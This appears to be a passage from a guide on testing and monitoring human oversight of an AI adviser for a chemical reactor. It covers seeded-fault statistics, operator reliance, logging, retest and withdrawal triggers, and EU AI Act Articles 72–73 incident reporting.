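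A high rejection rate doesn't show that oversight works either, because the operators may be rejecting good advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining rejection rates with reviews of individual cases. In a plant, an engineer could take ten rejected and ten accepted recommendations each quarter and work out from the records what the operator knew at the time.

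### How many seeded faults

If operators follow wrong advice with probability p, the chance that they reject n independent seeded faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the company needs enough faults to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 10%, n is 29, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. n is approximately 3/p, a formula *Counting the Bandages* also uses for the number of clean audits needed before anyone skips a review. The table shows how many more faults the company needs if it allows some failures.

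| Rate to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |

Operators who follow only 2% of wrong advice would have just a 56% chance of passing the shortest test, which has 29 faults and allows no failures. Their chance would rise to 88% on a test with 61 faults that allows two failures. This longer test is fairer to good crews without being easier for bad crews to pass.

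Small tests are hard to interpret when operators miss some of the faults. If operators follow the system's wrong advice on three of 20 seeded faults, the best estimate of their error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The operators could be excellent or almost as bad as the students in the first life-support experiment, 43% of whom followed the wrong diagnosis.

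A company also can't keep repeating a failed test until it passes. Operators who follow 10% of wrong advice have about a 5% chance of passing the 29-fault test in one attempt and a 9% chance of passing at least once in two. After a failure, the company should change the display, the procedure or the training before it tests again.

#### Repeated trials with the same people

These numbers assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same operator are not. An operator who always checks the pressure gauge will repeatedly catch faults that a colleague who never checks it will miss. Twenty-nine successes by one careful operator are therefore weak evidence about the rest of the crew. Operators may also become more alert after catching their first fault.

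Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials. If N is the total number of trials, m the number per operator and r the correlation between one operator's results, then

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, twenty operators with two faults each give 40 trials, equivalent to about 31 independent ones, which is enough for the 10% claim. Six operators with seven faults each give 42 trials, but these are equivalent to only 15 independent ones. The company can't estimate r from a test without failures, so it has to assume a cautious value.

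If the company tests every operator equally, it can be more confident about its current crew's average, but not about next year's recruits. The average could also hide one operator who follows all of the system's advice.

With a seeded fault in one of every ten runs, those 40 faults require 400 runs. At 20 minutes per run, that is about 133 hours of simulator time, or just under seven hours per operator. The company needs separate samples for false "continue", false "quench" and missing advice, because people who learn to catch one kind of failure may still miss another. All three samples would take about 20 hours per operator, which could fit into refresher training over a year or two.

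Dividing the results also weakens them. Twenty-nine clean trials, 15 by day and 14 by night, support a limit of 10% for the whole crew but a looser one, just under 20%, for each shift.

### Whether people behave the same when tested

Operators who know that someone is watching will probably check more carefully than usual, so a good test result may be weak evidence of how they check during real work. The research behind such tests raises a related doubt. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

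The objection applies mainly to passed tests, which show what the crew can do at its best. A failed test is still strong evidence that oversight is not working, because operators who follow wrong advice even when they expect a test are unlikely to do better at three in the morning with a batch to finish.

A company can estimate how much more wrong advice operators follow at work than in the simulator by comparing how often they check independent readings in each. Suppose that in the simulator they open the pressure reading after 95% of alarms and follow 10% of wrong advice. If they never catch an error without that reading, they catch about 95% of errors when they open it (0.90 / 0.95). If plant logs show that they open it after only 40% of real alarms, they would catch about 38% of errors at work (0.40 × 0.95) and follow about 62% of wrong advice. This estimate assumes that operators pay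 equal attention to the reading in both places, but even a rough correction is better than using the simulator's 10%.

The company can also make the test less conspicuous. It can spread seeded faults over ordinary training sessions, tell operators that some advice will be wrong without saying when, and avoid using the results to decide pay or discipline. Airports can insert false images during live screening because a second look at a bag harms nobody, but a chemical company must not show a false "continue" on a running reactor. After a real alarm is over, a supervisor can instead ask the operator what the pressure gauge read.

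### Monitoring in use

A test describes one version of the software and one crew at one time. To notice changes, the company should record the following for every recommendation during an alarm:

- the software version, the sensor values it received and any sensors out of service;
- the recommendation, including "no advice", and when it appeared;
- the independent readings at that moment, and which of them the operator opened;
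- the operator's own judgement, if the procedure asks for one first;
- the action, its time and the outcome.

Many plants already have much of this data. Amazu and colleagues report that control systems store operators' manual interventions but that companies rarely analyse them. At one gas exploration and production company, the way the data was recorded made it difficult to extract useful measures of behaviour. Before the adviser goes live, an engineer should try to reconstruct one complete alarm from the logs, because if that is impossible, the company will not be able to investigate an accident either.

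#### Changes in the advice and in reliance

To detect changes in the software, the company can run the adviser every month on a fixed library of recorded and simulated emergencies. If the advice on any case changes, the software has changed. This test won't detect changes in the plant, such as a new raw material or a fouled heat exchanger, so engineers also need to build new cases from recent operating data. The earlier risk calculation assumed wrong advice in 5% of cooling failures. If that assumption still held, ten or more wrong recommendations in 100 new simulated failures would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

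Changes in operators' reliance on the system are easiest to see in the checking rate, because every alarm provides data, whereas wrong advice is rare. If operators checked an independent reading after 45 of 50 alarms in one quarter and 35 of 50 in the next, chance would produce a difference this large only once or twice in 100 comparisons. Faster acceptance of advice is another warning sign. Neither measure shows that operators understood the readings they opened, so the company still needs occasional seeded faults.

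#### After an update

Langer and colleagues leave open how often companies should repeat empirical tests, and whether a software update or staff change should trigger a new one. For a reactor, whether to retest can depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | The whole library, then seeded faults of every kind affected by different advice |
| New screen layout or wording | Independent checks and time to act, with seeded faults |
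| Moved or replaced sensor | Which readings are still independent of the adviser and the trip |
| New operators or a smaller crew | Seeded faults with the people affected, under a realistic alarm load |
| Nothing for a year | A small sample of each kind of fault |

Because operators may gradually check a better model less, the company should repeat the test a few months after the update.

#### When to withdraw the system

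The company should decide in advance what would make it switch the adviser off. For the reactor, reasonable triggers would be ten wrong recommendations in 100 simulated cooling failures, a failed seeded-fault test, the loss of the independent pressure reading, or a "continue" recommendation that nobody can explain during a real cooling failure. Without fixed triggers, managers who have paid for the software can keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

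Switching off the adviser is risky too, because operators who are used to it will be slower without it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timing in exercises how long people take to halt a system. If the crew can't cope in drills without the adviser, the company may have to run the reactor at a lower rate or stop production until it has fixed and retested the software.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

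Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, following a written plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for listed uses. The provider isn't on site to see whether operators check the pressure gauge, so the plan will be of little use unless the purchase contract requires the chemical company to share its logs.

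Article 73 covers serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition, an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

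Because indirect harm counts, a vendor can't avoid reporting an explosion by pointing out that the operator accepted the advice.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system learns of the incident.

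| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete if a full one follows. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that updates its software automatically should therefore be able to freeze the version involved, since routine retraining could destroy the evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

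The chemical company will usually know about an accident before the vendor does and should tell the vendor the same day. If it can't reach the vendor, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes over the vendor's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

#### Which systems fall outside

Some providers of listed-use systems have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of critical infrastructure under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The provider of a gas network's leak adviser might qualify, but the exemption depends on the provider's own duties, and the directive may cover the gas company but not its software vendor. The reactor adviser's provider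 can't use this exemption when the system is high-risk because it is part of a pressure vessel.

Sources disagree about when the reporting duty starts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. They disagree because the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but did not mention Article 73. The later dates are more convincing, since a duty that applies only to high-risk systems can hardly operate before the rules defining those systems take effect. Because existing systems are exempt, the vendor of an advisory system installed in July 2028 might never have to report an explosion under Article 73.

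The reporting duty also leaves out near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. But if the reactor adviser recommends "continue" during a cooling failure and the operator quenches the reaction in time, nobody is hurt and the vendor probably has nothing to report. An operator at another site with the same software may not look at the gauge. Chemical companies should therefore send the vendor every wrong recommendation made during an alarm, including those their operators caught, and require the vendor to warn its other customers.
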